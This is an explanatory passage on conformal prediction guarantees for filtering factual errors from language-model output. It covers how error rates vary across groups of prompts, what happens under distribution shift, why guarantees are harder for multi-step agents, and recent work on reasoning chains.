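The conformal guarantee holds on average over prompts, so the error rate can be much higher for some kinds of prompt. Suppose 90% of prompts concern famous people and the rest concern obscure people. If 5% of the filtered answers about famous people and 55% of those about obscure people contain an error, the overall error rate is 10%, which meets the guarantee.

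Cherian and colleagues found a similar pattern in over 8,000 biographies. With a single cutoff, the error rate varied with how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. They then let the cutoff depend on features of the prompt, which can guarantee the target rate within each of several groups chosen in advance. This kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. They still had to allow up to three false claims per biography to keep a useful amount of text. A guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

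The guarantee can also fail when users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. If prompts about obscure people grow to half of the total in the example, the error rate rises from 10% to 30%. Guarantees within groups help because if the error rate is 10% in every group, the overall rate stays at 10% however the proportions change. These guarantees don't help if the questions within a group become harder or a new kind of question appears. Cherian and colleagues can cover shifts that they specify in advance, and they leave other kinds to future research.

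Guarantees are harder to give for agents, which take many steps and act on the results. If each of 20 steps has a 10% chance of error, the per-step guarantees still allow an error in every run. Allowing 0.5% per step would limit the total to 10%, but this needs at least 199 calibration cases for each step. A developer can instead treat each run as one case and score it by its worst step, in which case 99 runs are enough. However, if a filter removes a claim partway through a run, the agent may act differently afterward, and the filtered runs are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs.

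A simpler version of this problem arises in reasoning. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends claim removal to chains of reasoning, where deleting one step can leave a later one unsupported. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) aims to certify the first part of a chain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* identifies at least three sources of uncertainty in agents that the aleatoric and epistemic categories do not fully capture. For instance, noise in an agent's observations looks random at the time, but the agent may be able to reduce it by checking again.
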